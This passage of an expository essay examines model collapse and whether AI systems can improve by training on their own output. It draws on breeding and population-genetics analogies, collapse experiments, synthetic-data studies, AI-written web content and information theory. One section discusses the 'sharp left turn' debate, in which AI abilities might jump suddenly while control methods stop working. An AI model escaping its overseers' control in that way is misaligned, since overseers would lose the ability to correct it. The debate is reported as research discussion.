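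Selection can also be unintentional. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. The outcome depended mostly on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. At a low setting, the pictures became blurrier each round. At a high setting, which users often choose because the first pictures look good, colours became saturated and patterns began to repeat. Yoon and colleagues model this as a breeder discarding the animals at one end of the range, which shifts the average by a steady amount every generation. Even when 90% of the images in each round were real, a standard measure of distance from the original pictures doubled within six rounds. Drift with that much immigration should do almost no damage, so the migration formulas cannot fully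 explain real training.

### Raters as breeders

Training on human ratings closely resembles biological evolution if the comparison is with domestic breeding rather than evolution in the wild. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets these conditions as well as evolution in the wild does. They regard present AI development as domestication, because people control which systems get successors. They argue against the claim, which they attribute to Dan Hendrycks, that evolution will make AI systems selfish. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, and some vicious ones, depending on what they wanted.

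Breeding also shows how much selection can change a population without new material from outside. The Illinois Long Term Selection Experiment began with a single population of maize in 1896. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* reports that kernels in the starting population contained 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. After 100 generations of selection, the high-protein line had reached 32% protein and the high-oil line 20% oil. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content between the high and low lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. Selection gradually combined many small genetic advantages that no single plant had carried together, and new mutations may have added others. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* notes that the high lines were still responding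 to selection, whereas the low-oil line had stopped because its oil content was already near zero.

No outside maize entered this population, but the measurement of each year's kernels came from outside. The experiment is therefore a fair analogue of a model that writes all its own training data while an independent check scores it. It also shows that a population can exceed its best founding member. But the breeders could measure oil as accurately at 20% as at 5%. If they had judged it by taste, progress would presumably have slowed once they could no longer taste the difference, as it does when raters can't see the gap in a proof. Breeders also sometimes select on flawed proxies. In the transgene study, selecting plants for the activity of an inserted gene in effect selected for a native gene with the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on.

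### The ratchet and the error threshold

In a population that reproduces without sex, a loss that reaches every individual is permanent because no intact copy remains. Harmful mutations can accumulate this way, a process that geneticists call Muller's ratchet. Gilestro found a similar effect in a simulated lineage that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference and never recovered the missing items. The loss was permanent because the reference had changed. If the real data still contains an item, fresh samples can bring it back. Once models have written much of the web, a laboratory with an archive of old pages is therefore in a better position than one that has only the current web.

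The chemist Manfred Eigen described a different limit in 1971. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, explains it as a cap on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. Suppose the best genome has L letters, each of which changes with probability u during copying, and produces s times as many copies as its mutants. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, or about e^(−uL). The best genome persists only if s·e^(−uL) exceeds one, so L must be below ln(s)/u. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives the usual example, in which an error rate of 1% limits the genome to about 100 letters. That corresponds to an s of roughly 2.7, and even an s of 100 would raise the limit only to about 460 letters.

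Unlike Muller's ratchet, which needs a finite population, the error threshold would apply even to an infinite one. It depends, however, on the fitness of the mutants. Wilke, citing a mathematical proof, holds that the threshold cannot occur if some mutations are lethal, while *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* maintains that it can.

The parallel with model training is loose but suggestive. If a model relearns a 1,000-step procedure from examples and gets each step wrong 1% of the time, only about one attempt in 23,000 will be right throughout. A judge that only mildly preferred correct versions would not preserve the procedure against that much error, but a proof checker that rejected every flawed version could, as long as the model made enough attempts for at least one to succeed. The judge's reliability matters more as the knowledge becomes longer and more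 intricate.

### Where training departs from biology

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, while gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, which change would reduce the penalty. It therefore reaches a target far faster than blind variation could. But the target still comes from the training data or the score. If a model's objective is to reproduce its predecessor's output, precise gradients make it a more faithful copy.

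Developers can also keep old data, which considerably weakens the drift argument, because Wright-Fisher drift assumes that each generation replaces the last. If the pool starts with 200 real samples and every generation adds 200 more, the newest batch makes up half of the pool, then a third, then a quarter. In Riis's equations, the variance that each batch adds depends on the square of its share, so the total loss of diversity stays below about 0.3% however long the process runs, whereas full replacement would eventually destroy all diversity. Accumulation protects what the original data contained, but it doesn't identify which of the model's new outputs are improvements.

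A model's weights can be copied exactly, whereas Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most one in ten billion per base pair for cells with a nucleus. Generations of models diverge because each one relearns from samples, and a developer who dislikes the result can return to an earlier version. Useful methods also pass between unrelated models, much as some bacteria exchange genes, and engineers make large changes whose effects they can partly predict. Boudry and Friederich consider such directed evolution less Darwinian. An engineer with good judgement can discard many bad designs without building them, but a model that takes over the engineer's job has to supply that judgement itself.

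Models can have several parents. Gilestro trained three versions of one small language model on different kinds of puzzle and merged their weight changes. The merged model answered 65% of questions correctly, against 59% for its best parent. Merging can therefore combine skills that different models already have, as sex combines genes. On harder tasks with a larger model, simple averaging did no better than the best specialist, because it diluted what each specialist had learned. In another experiment, which ran for six generations, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every time fell to 27%, those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%, and those that never merged reached 80%. Gilestro chose the proportions of each merge in this experiment by testing candidates on questions that a program marked right or wrong, so the merging relied on an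 external signal.

### Whether evolution says anything about AI progress

Writers on AI risk often cite human evolution as evidence that abilities can increase suddenly. Evolution improved brains slowly for millions of years, and then human civilisation transformed the planet in a few thousand. Some expect AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities grow abruptly across many domains while the methods for controlling it stop working.

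In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the rapid jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

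AI developers put most of their computing power into training a large model and keep the result, rather than discarding billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment to the design. Pope therefore sees no comparable store of wasted learning that AI could start to use, and concludes that human evolution is no guide to the pace of AI progress. On this view, fast progress is still possible through AI systems that do AI research or gather new training data.

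In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that these two routes closely resemble what human culture did, as people found better ways to teach each other and produced better material to teach from. He also objects to the standard of evidence. He argues that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress from AI, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence against gradual progress.

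Pope's arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that AI training will produce a jump as large as the human one, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation of the human jump. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, and songbirds pass on songs, yet none of these species has developed anything like a civilisation. Human culture must have had something more than a way to pass knowledge between generations, perhaps language or the ability to build on earlier discoveries, and nobody knows which factor was decisive. That uncertainty leaves Mowshowitz's point some force, though it doesn't support any particular forecast.

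### Culture as a closer comparison

Culture resembles model training more closely than genetic evolution does, because learners acquire it from examples that earlier learners produced. It also drifts as it passes from one learner to the next. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) compares a chain of learners to the game of Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Linguists run a more careful version, called iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's lesson. According to *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, iterated learning by itself generally makes languages simpler and more regular. Learners favour what is easy to learn, whether or not it is useful.

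Yet human knowledge has grown enormously, and much of the growth came from using observations to correct inherited beliefs. The Julian calendar assumed a year of 365.25 days, which is about 11 minutes too long. Scribes could copy it perfectly for centuries and still preserve the error. By 1582 the spring equinox fell about ten days early, and the calendar's reformers knew this because astronomers had observed the sun.

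Mathematics is a difficult case for the view that all progress needs such contact. In a comment under Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes observes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They receive no new data, and no outside authority tells them which proofs are right. Byrnes wrote that the language models of the time had no comparable way to keep improving their weights without limit. Developers have since trained models extensively on checked answers, but the checking adds an external signal that the mathematicians did not have. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes relates the mathematicians' kind of learning to the human ability to tell whether ideas fit together.

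A population drifts without selection, but its members can do some of the selecting themselves if they can recognise mistakes they are capable of making. Mathematicians do this, so the biological argument proves less than it seems to. However, that ability is hard to keep reliable. In the early twentieth century, the Italian school of algebraic geometry came to rely heavily on the intuition of its leading members and accepted several theorems that turned out to be false. Other mathematicians had to rebuild much of the subject with stricter methods of proof.

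## What happened when models were trained on unfiltered and model-written data

The equations for random drift predict that a model retrained on its own output will lose rare content first and most of its variety later. But they assume a learner that copies frequencies perfectly, and real networks also make mistakes. Several teams have therefore tested the prediction by retraining actual models on their own output. Some report collapse, while others report that developers can easily avoid it. The experiments differ mainly in what the teams did with the older data, and the teams also disagree about what counts as collapse.

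### Nine generations of a small model

The best-known experiment appeared in *Nature*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process. The published samples run to generation nine.

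The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking among 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or about half a bit per token. The paper also gives a mean of 34 for the first fine-tuned model, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much perplexity rose. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models still learned much of the task from model-written text.

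The samples look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture and misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more and more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, as expected from drift. They also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Drift only removes content, so this text must come from the networks' own errors, passed from one generation to the next.

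In another run, the researchers trained for ten passes instead of five and mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training data. Performance declined only slightly.

Two features of the main run favoured collapse. Each dataset replaced the last, and the models wrote with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search discards rare content by design, in addition to whatever is lost by chance. The researchers penalised repeats to test whether repetitive phrasing was to blame, but this made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

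### Keeping the old data

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model's output is added to all the earlier data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data therefore came from models, though much stronger ones than those being trained.

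The table gives the average prediction penalty on the original kind of story. The penalty uses natural logarithms, so 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 and 2.91 to about 18.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, replaced with a larger synthetic set | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | not run | 1.75 |
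| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 2.23 | not run | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation of replacement, the small GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91 at normal temperature and 9.85 at temperature 0.3. Lower temperatures favour probable text, which speeds up the damage considerably. Beam search also favours probable text, so it looks like an important factor in the *Nature* experiment. Accumulation's advantage does not come only from having more data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the replacement models an all-synthetic dataset as big as the accumulated one (the column for the larger synthetic set), the models still got worse, though more slowly.

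The accumulating models ended up slightly better than the first generation. Another pair of runs suggests that this gain came from extra training rather than self-improvement, because the small models had not finished learning from the real data. With a fifth of the stories, the first model's penalty was 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, while training three times over the same real stories lowered it to 1.99.

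A proof for a much simpler learner shows why accumulation works. Each generation fits a straight-line rule to noisy data and labels the next batch with that rule plus fresh noise. Under replacement, the noise from every generation carries over in full, so after n generations the expected error is n times the first model's. Under accumulation, each batch's noise is weighted by the square of its share of the pool, as in Riis's equations for drift. The error multiple is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred generations, the error is 100 times the original under replacement and about 1.6 times under accumulation. If every dataset is entirely synthetic but grows in size, the multiple is about 5.2 and keeps rising slowly and indefinitely.

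The protection is weaker for rare content. When the team trained image generators on celebrity faces, the error still rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and other accessories largely disappeared.

*Collapse or Thrive* repeats the comparison with two simple statistical estimators and with language-model fine-tuning, and finds that all three collapse when new data replaces the old. It also considers a developer who keeps all the data but can train on only a fixed amount each time. Performance then declines gradually. This case is perhaps the most realistic, since computing budgets are finite and the share of real data in any fixed-size sample keeps shrinking.

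### A fixed share of wrong data

A result published later in 2024 seems to say the opposite. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The learner is again a straight-line rule, with d weights and n examples. A share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong it is. When n is much larger than d, and σ² is the noise in the labels, the error is approximately

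σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the model's error eventually stops falling. It can keep falling only if the synthetic share of the data goes to zero.

The floor can be extremely low, however, because it is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. At 1% synthetic data it is one ten-thousandth of c², at 10% it is a hundredth, and at 50% it is a quarter. If σ² and c² are both 1, a developer with 1% synthetic data would need about 10,000 examples per weight before the floor mattered as much as ordinary noise. With 10%, about 100 examples per weight would be enough. The claim about 1% is therefore mathematically true, but it sounds more alarming than these figures justify.

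The theorem and the accumulation results are compatible because error can stay below a fixed limit without ever falling to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold the size of each batch fixed and ask whether error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues let the training set grow and ask whether error keeps falling within one generation.

Their theorem also depends on the synthetic data being wrong in a consistent direction, so that adding more of it doesn't average out the error. They define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the real one, so human text that systematically misstates a subject would produce the same floor.

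The experiments with actual language models are less conclusive than the proof. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on stories written by the open model Mixtral, mixed with imitations written by a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the models' progress, and the researchers expect progress to plateau with more data. In a separate test with models trained only on imitations, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about ten billion tokens and worse beyond about thirty billion. With enough data, the larger models apparently used their extra capacity to learn the imitator's peculiarities.

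### Eight meanings of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three are based on average error and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or an increase without limit. Four describe changes in the shape of the distribution, which are vanishing variety, the loss of rare content, the blurring together of distinct categories, and the appearance of material unlike anything in the real data. The last is that additional data no longer helps as much as it used to.

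Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment, an image generator was trained partly on faces it had generated, and a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as unlimited growth in error, and cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

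Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the *Nature* experiment. In an earlier version of that paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They argue that the models had not collapsed under three of the eight definitions: error that grows without limit, the blurring of categories and the loss of rare content. The models had collapsed under another definition, because the later ones wrote text unlike anything in the original.

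They find a similar slip in the theory. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the last, the expected distance from the original grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts, not because the variance shrinks, as readers might assume. With 100 samples per generation, each round adds one hundredth of the original variance to the expected squared displacement, so the centre takes a hundred rounds to drift by about one standard deviation, while any developer is likely to run only a handful.

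Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forms of collapse depend on unrealistic set-ups and that the loss of rare content is the serious threat. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the premise that datasets grow as developers add new text to the old is well supported. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

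### How little real data is enough

In June, Caswell (2026) wrote in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop* that tiny amounts of human data might keep AI from degrading itself. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the remedy as a single human-made data point. Both articles cover work published in *Physical Review Letters* in May. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) is an earlier version of that work.

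The paper studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. One of its examples is a row of ten magnets, each pointing up or down. In each round, the researchers generated 50 configurations from the model and refitted it to them. Without outside data, the model always ends up producing a row in which all the magnets point the same way. When the researchers added one outside configuration in every round, the model never got stuck in ten million rounds.

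The press reports leave out that the data point has to arrive every round, and they don't explain how little it achieves. It prevents collapse, but keeping the model accurate takes a good deal more real data. Suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of heads, which is actually one half, and each round adds one real toss to a large number of simulated ones. Under the paper's long-run formula, every estimate between zero and one is then equally likely, so the model's estimate carries no information about the coin. With 10 real tosses per round, the estimate is typically within about 0.11 of the truth, and with 100, within about 0.035. This agrees with Gilestro's migration formula, in which one real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity.

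Jangjoo and colleagues found that a built-in preference for moderate parameter values can also prevent freezing in some models without any outside data, though the result then reflects the preference the designer chose. For a model of random counts, the preference they tried didn't help, and the counts dwindled to zero unless real data was added. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and may behave differently.

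Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask whether recycled output makes generation harder in principle, for any learner. In their game, an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. Each round, the opponent shows the generator one valid string, and the generator replies with a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some round onwards, it produces only valid strings it hasn't been shown. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

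When a generator's own outputs may be replayed among its examples, the effect depends on what it could guarantee before. If it could succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, the same for every language in the collection, it can still do so with no more examples. It restricts its early outputs and discounts strings it may have produced itself, much as developers use watermarks and data cleaning. If the required number may vary by language, replay makes it impossible to guarantee success after such a number for some infinite collections. The generator can still succeed eventually for any collection that can be written out as a list, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take.

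Replay does the most harm when the generator must name a whole language each round, which resembles a company releasing a model that anyone can use to produce text. The opponent can then show the generator any string from any language it has named so far, and this can defeat the generator even if the collection of languages is finite. These are worst-case results against a malicious opponent. The generator also needs only to produce valid, new strings to win, so it could win by writing correct trivialities forever. Even the positive results therefore don't show whether rare knowledge is preserved.

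### Text written for training

The collapse experiments train models on unfiltered model output, but developers who use synthetic data usually have a model rewrite human pages or write lessons, and then discard the poor results. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models to compare these practices. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages. When there was a lot of training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone.

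Models trained only on textbook-style lessons did worse, with noticeably higher penalties on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing these lessons showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generators much larger than about eight billion weights didn't reliably produce better training data. The study covers a single round of training, so it can't show what would happen if each new model rephrased the web for the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that how much synthetic data is safe in a repeated loop depends on the task.

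Rephrasing probably works because the facts come from the human-written page. If a forum post explains how to repair a particular Bulgarian tractor, the rewritten version is still about that tractor, even if the model would rarely mention it unprompted. Rare subjects keep roughly the frequency they had in the human pages, and the new wording gives the next model another way to learn the same facts. A model that writes a textbook from memory also has to supply the facts, and it will tend to choose common ones. By the definitions used here, rephrasing is a form of grounding rather than a closed loop.

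Filtering can raise the share of correct answers. Six of the sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 were right, or 37.5%. A filter that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would raise that share to about 73%. The gain comes entirely from the filter's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Test scores could also improve after training on synthetic text because the generator has reproduced questions from the tests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for runs of ten tokens shared with any test item. In the worst combination of prompt and generator, it found them in 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. This check would miss paraphrased questions, but leakage on that scale is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

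### Human text without a filter

Human-written text isn't necessarily good training material. Much of the web consists of advertisements, menus and near-duplicates, and removing them helps considerably. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 3 model grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. With the same amount of training, using the filtered text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

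This result gives little support to self-improvement, because the language model only had to recognise useful pages that people had written. The filter helped the next model learn information that was already in the data. It also favoured pages that resemble school lessons, and scores improved most on exams that cover such lessons.

Training on low-quality human text can make a model worse. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, continued training four language models on posts from X. They defined junk either by engagement (short, very popular posts) or by content (such as clickbait), and compared it with an equal amount of other posts. As the share of high-engagement junk rose from zero to 100%, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.9% to 57.2%, and a score for finding information in long texts fell from 84.4 to 52.3.

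Most of the additional errors occurred when models skipped steps in their reasoning. More instruction tuning and more clean text repaired only part of the damage. No developer would finish a model's training on viral posts, so the size of the effect means little for commercial systems. The study is useful because the models in its control group also trained on posts from X and did much better.

Removing all toxic text from training data can also make a model's toxicity harder to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion weights on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of material from the forum 4chan. More 4chan data made the models more toxic before any intervention. It also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so a later intervention on their activations could suppress it with less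 harm to other abilities. A model apparently needs to see some toxic text to learn what toxicity is. The same may hold for false proofs and bad arguments, in which case developers would do better to label them than to delete them. Noise in the data may also matter less if a model first trains on synthetic data, a step that *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports to be beneficial.

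### AI text on the web and in deployed systems

Developers who train on web data now train on a lot of model output, whether they intend to or not. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, over a third did. The second estimate is less certain because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random subset, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

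| Domain | Pages flagged, early 2021 | Pages flagged, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so most of the pages flagged that year are presumably false alarms. The 2026 figures for universities and governments are barely above the 2021 level. Besides using archives from before 2022, developers can still find plenty of human text by choosing sources carefully. The share of AI-written pages also differs from the share of AI-written training data, because developers filter heavily and add books, code and licensed material.

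There is no good evidence that any of this has damaged a deployed model. Live Science reports that collapse hasn't happened in a system in active use. The public record of OpenAI's pretrained models is consistent with this, as their predictions of unseen code have improved faster in 2026 than before. But average performance on common material could keep improving while knowledge of minor languages or obscure trades got worse, and the loss of rare content is the form of collapse that the experiments best support. Such a loss would also be hard to trace to its source. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give no procedure for deciding whether unlabelled text is contaminated.

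Model-written pages can also narrow a system's answers without any retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this with models from three companies. A model answered a question from real web pages, then the researchers had a model expand one or more of the answers into articles and added them to the pages it would read in the next round. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 gave ten different lists at first. After five rounds, every list named the same people, and one streamer who had often appeared at the start was gone.

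Answers didn't converge in control runs without articles the models had written themselves. One such article was enough to start convergence, because the models cited their own writing disproportionately. Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, left out factual questions with one correct answer, where convergence would be welcome. They also added no new human-written articles during the simulations, so the results probably overstate how quickly answers would narrow on the real web.

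## The information argument against closed loops, and the reply from computation

Experiments on model collapse test particular models and datasets, but a mathematical argument covers every closed loop. According to this argument, a model cannot gain information about anything outside itself by training on its own output, whatever its architecture and however much computing power it uses. The argument is valid, but it does not rule out self-improvement, because a model can become more capable without gaining information in the technical sense.

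### Why self-imitation has no direction

Suppose a model gives each possible text x a probability Q(x). A successor, which gives it a probability R(x), trains on an unlimited supply of the first model's samples. Zenil and colleagues split the successor's average penalty into two terms:

average penalty = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model, which the successor cannot change. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for using R to predict texts from Q, and it equals Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/R(x)). It is never negative and is zero only when R and Q are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

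The model answered 17 × 24 with 398 nine times in sixteen, 408 (the correct answer) six times and 418 once. On these answers, a copy of the model has an average penalty of 1.25 bits per answer. A far better successor, which gives probabilities of 0.90 to 408, 0.08 to 398 and 0.02 to 418, has a higher penalty of about 2.46 bits, so training on these answers would push it back towards the old mistakes. Adding a filter or a reward changes which successor counts as best.

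A model that imperfectly copies another can still outperform it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports gains from self-distillation when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. In self-distillation, a new model learns from the output of an earlier model of the same kind. The gains may arise because the first model memorised chance patterns in its small dataset that the second did not learn.

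### Why information about the world cannot rise

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X. It is symmetric, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X).

For example, when someone flips a fair coin in a closed room, anyone outside has one bit of uncertainty about the result. A witness who reports the result correctly 90% of the time reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. If a second person repeats the report with the same accuracy, the final version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. A thousand people who heard the same report can't together know more about the coin than the report contained.

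The data-processing inequality states this in general. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply it to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn about, and let W₁ be its weights in the first round. The model generates data D₁ using only W₁ and random numbers that have nothing to do with X. Someone who already has the weights therefore learns nothing more about X from the data, so I(X; W₁, D₁) = I(X; W₁). Training then computes the new weights W₂ from W₁, D₁ and more random numbers of the same kind. By the inequality,

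I(X; W₂) ≤ I(X; W₁, D₁) = I(X; W₁).

The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the information never exceeds its starting level. Letting the model grade its own answers doesn't change this, because the grades also come from the weights. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that random sampling doesn't change it either. Sampling gives a filter more candidates to choose from, but it contains no information about which are right.

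An external signal S raises the limit to I(X; W₁) + I(X; S | W₁). The second term is the information the signal provides about X beyond what the weights already contain. It can be positive for a thermometer reading but is zero for a second copy of the model. Li and colleagues count frozen judges and fixed teacher models as external signals. That is too broad if the frozen judge is an earlier version of the student, because such a judge can restore information that later versions have lost but can't take them above the level at which the process began.

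A judge that keeps changing may do worse than that. Li and colleagues trained one to infer from a conversation what standards an answer should meet, then to decide whether the answer met them. They retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer each time. It eventually rejected nearly all of them, though each critique looked reasonable by itself.

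The inequality allows the information to stay constant, as it would if every update left the weights unchanged. It therefore doesn't predict collapse on its own, although Li and colleagues describe collapse as the predicted outcome of a closed loop. Loops can also deteriorate for other reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. According to the paper's implementation details, this run checked answers against the known correct ones, so the loop was not closed and the theorem cannot explain its decline.

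### Truths with no entropy

A model can only have mutual information with a target that could have turned out differently. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so its entropy is zero and no model has any mutual information with it, however good or bad its arithmetic. A model that stops answering 398 and starts answering 408 has improved without gaining information, and the inequality still holds because the mutual information is zero before and after. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that in Shannon's information theory, anything that isn't random contains no information. The usual form of the argument against closed loops therefore doesn't show whether a model can improve at mathematics without an external signal.

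A second theory does cover fixed objects. It measures the information in an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a matching rule that no deterministic procedure can increase the information one object contains about another by more than a constant, and that a procedure using random numbers can do so only with negligible probability.

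But this measure does not account for computation. A few lines of code can print every product of two ten-digit numbers, so the full table contains hardly more information than the code. By the same reasoning, the chess program AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. Finzi and colleagues consider this conclusion clearly mistaken.

*Information, Processes and Games* (2016) mentions an eminent physicist who demanded to know how anyone could speak of information increasing in computation when this is impossible under Shannon's theory. It replies that the increase is relative to a user: the person reading the output may gain a great deal of information even though the system as a whole gains none. Much of the value of computing comes from discarding information the user doesn't need.

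### Information that takes work to reach

Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a search. A row of 1,024 positions contains a single mark, which is equally likely to be anywhere. Finding it resolves log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty, and the row contains all 10 from the start. Suppose a learner has time to inspect only 512 positions. Half the time it finds the mark, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, the mark could be in any of the 512 positions it didn't inspect, which leaves 9 bits. On average 4.5 bits remain, so the learner has obtained 5.5 of the 10.

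With 256 inspections it would have obtained about 2.8 bits, and with 768, 8 bits. The data never changes, and no step violates the data-processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract about the target. This amount can rise as the budget grows, up to the limit set by the data.

The learner in that example has not looked at all the data, but even someone who has seen all of it may be unable to extract the information it contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's terms, the messages may contain complete information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but an analyst who can only read plain language learns nothing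 from them.

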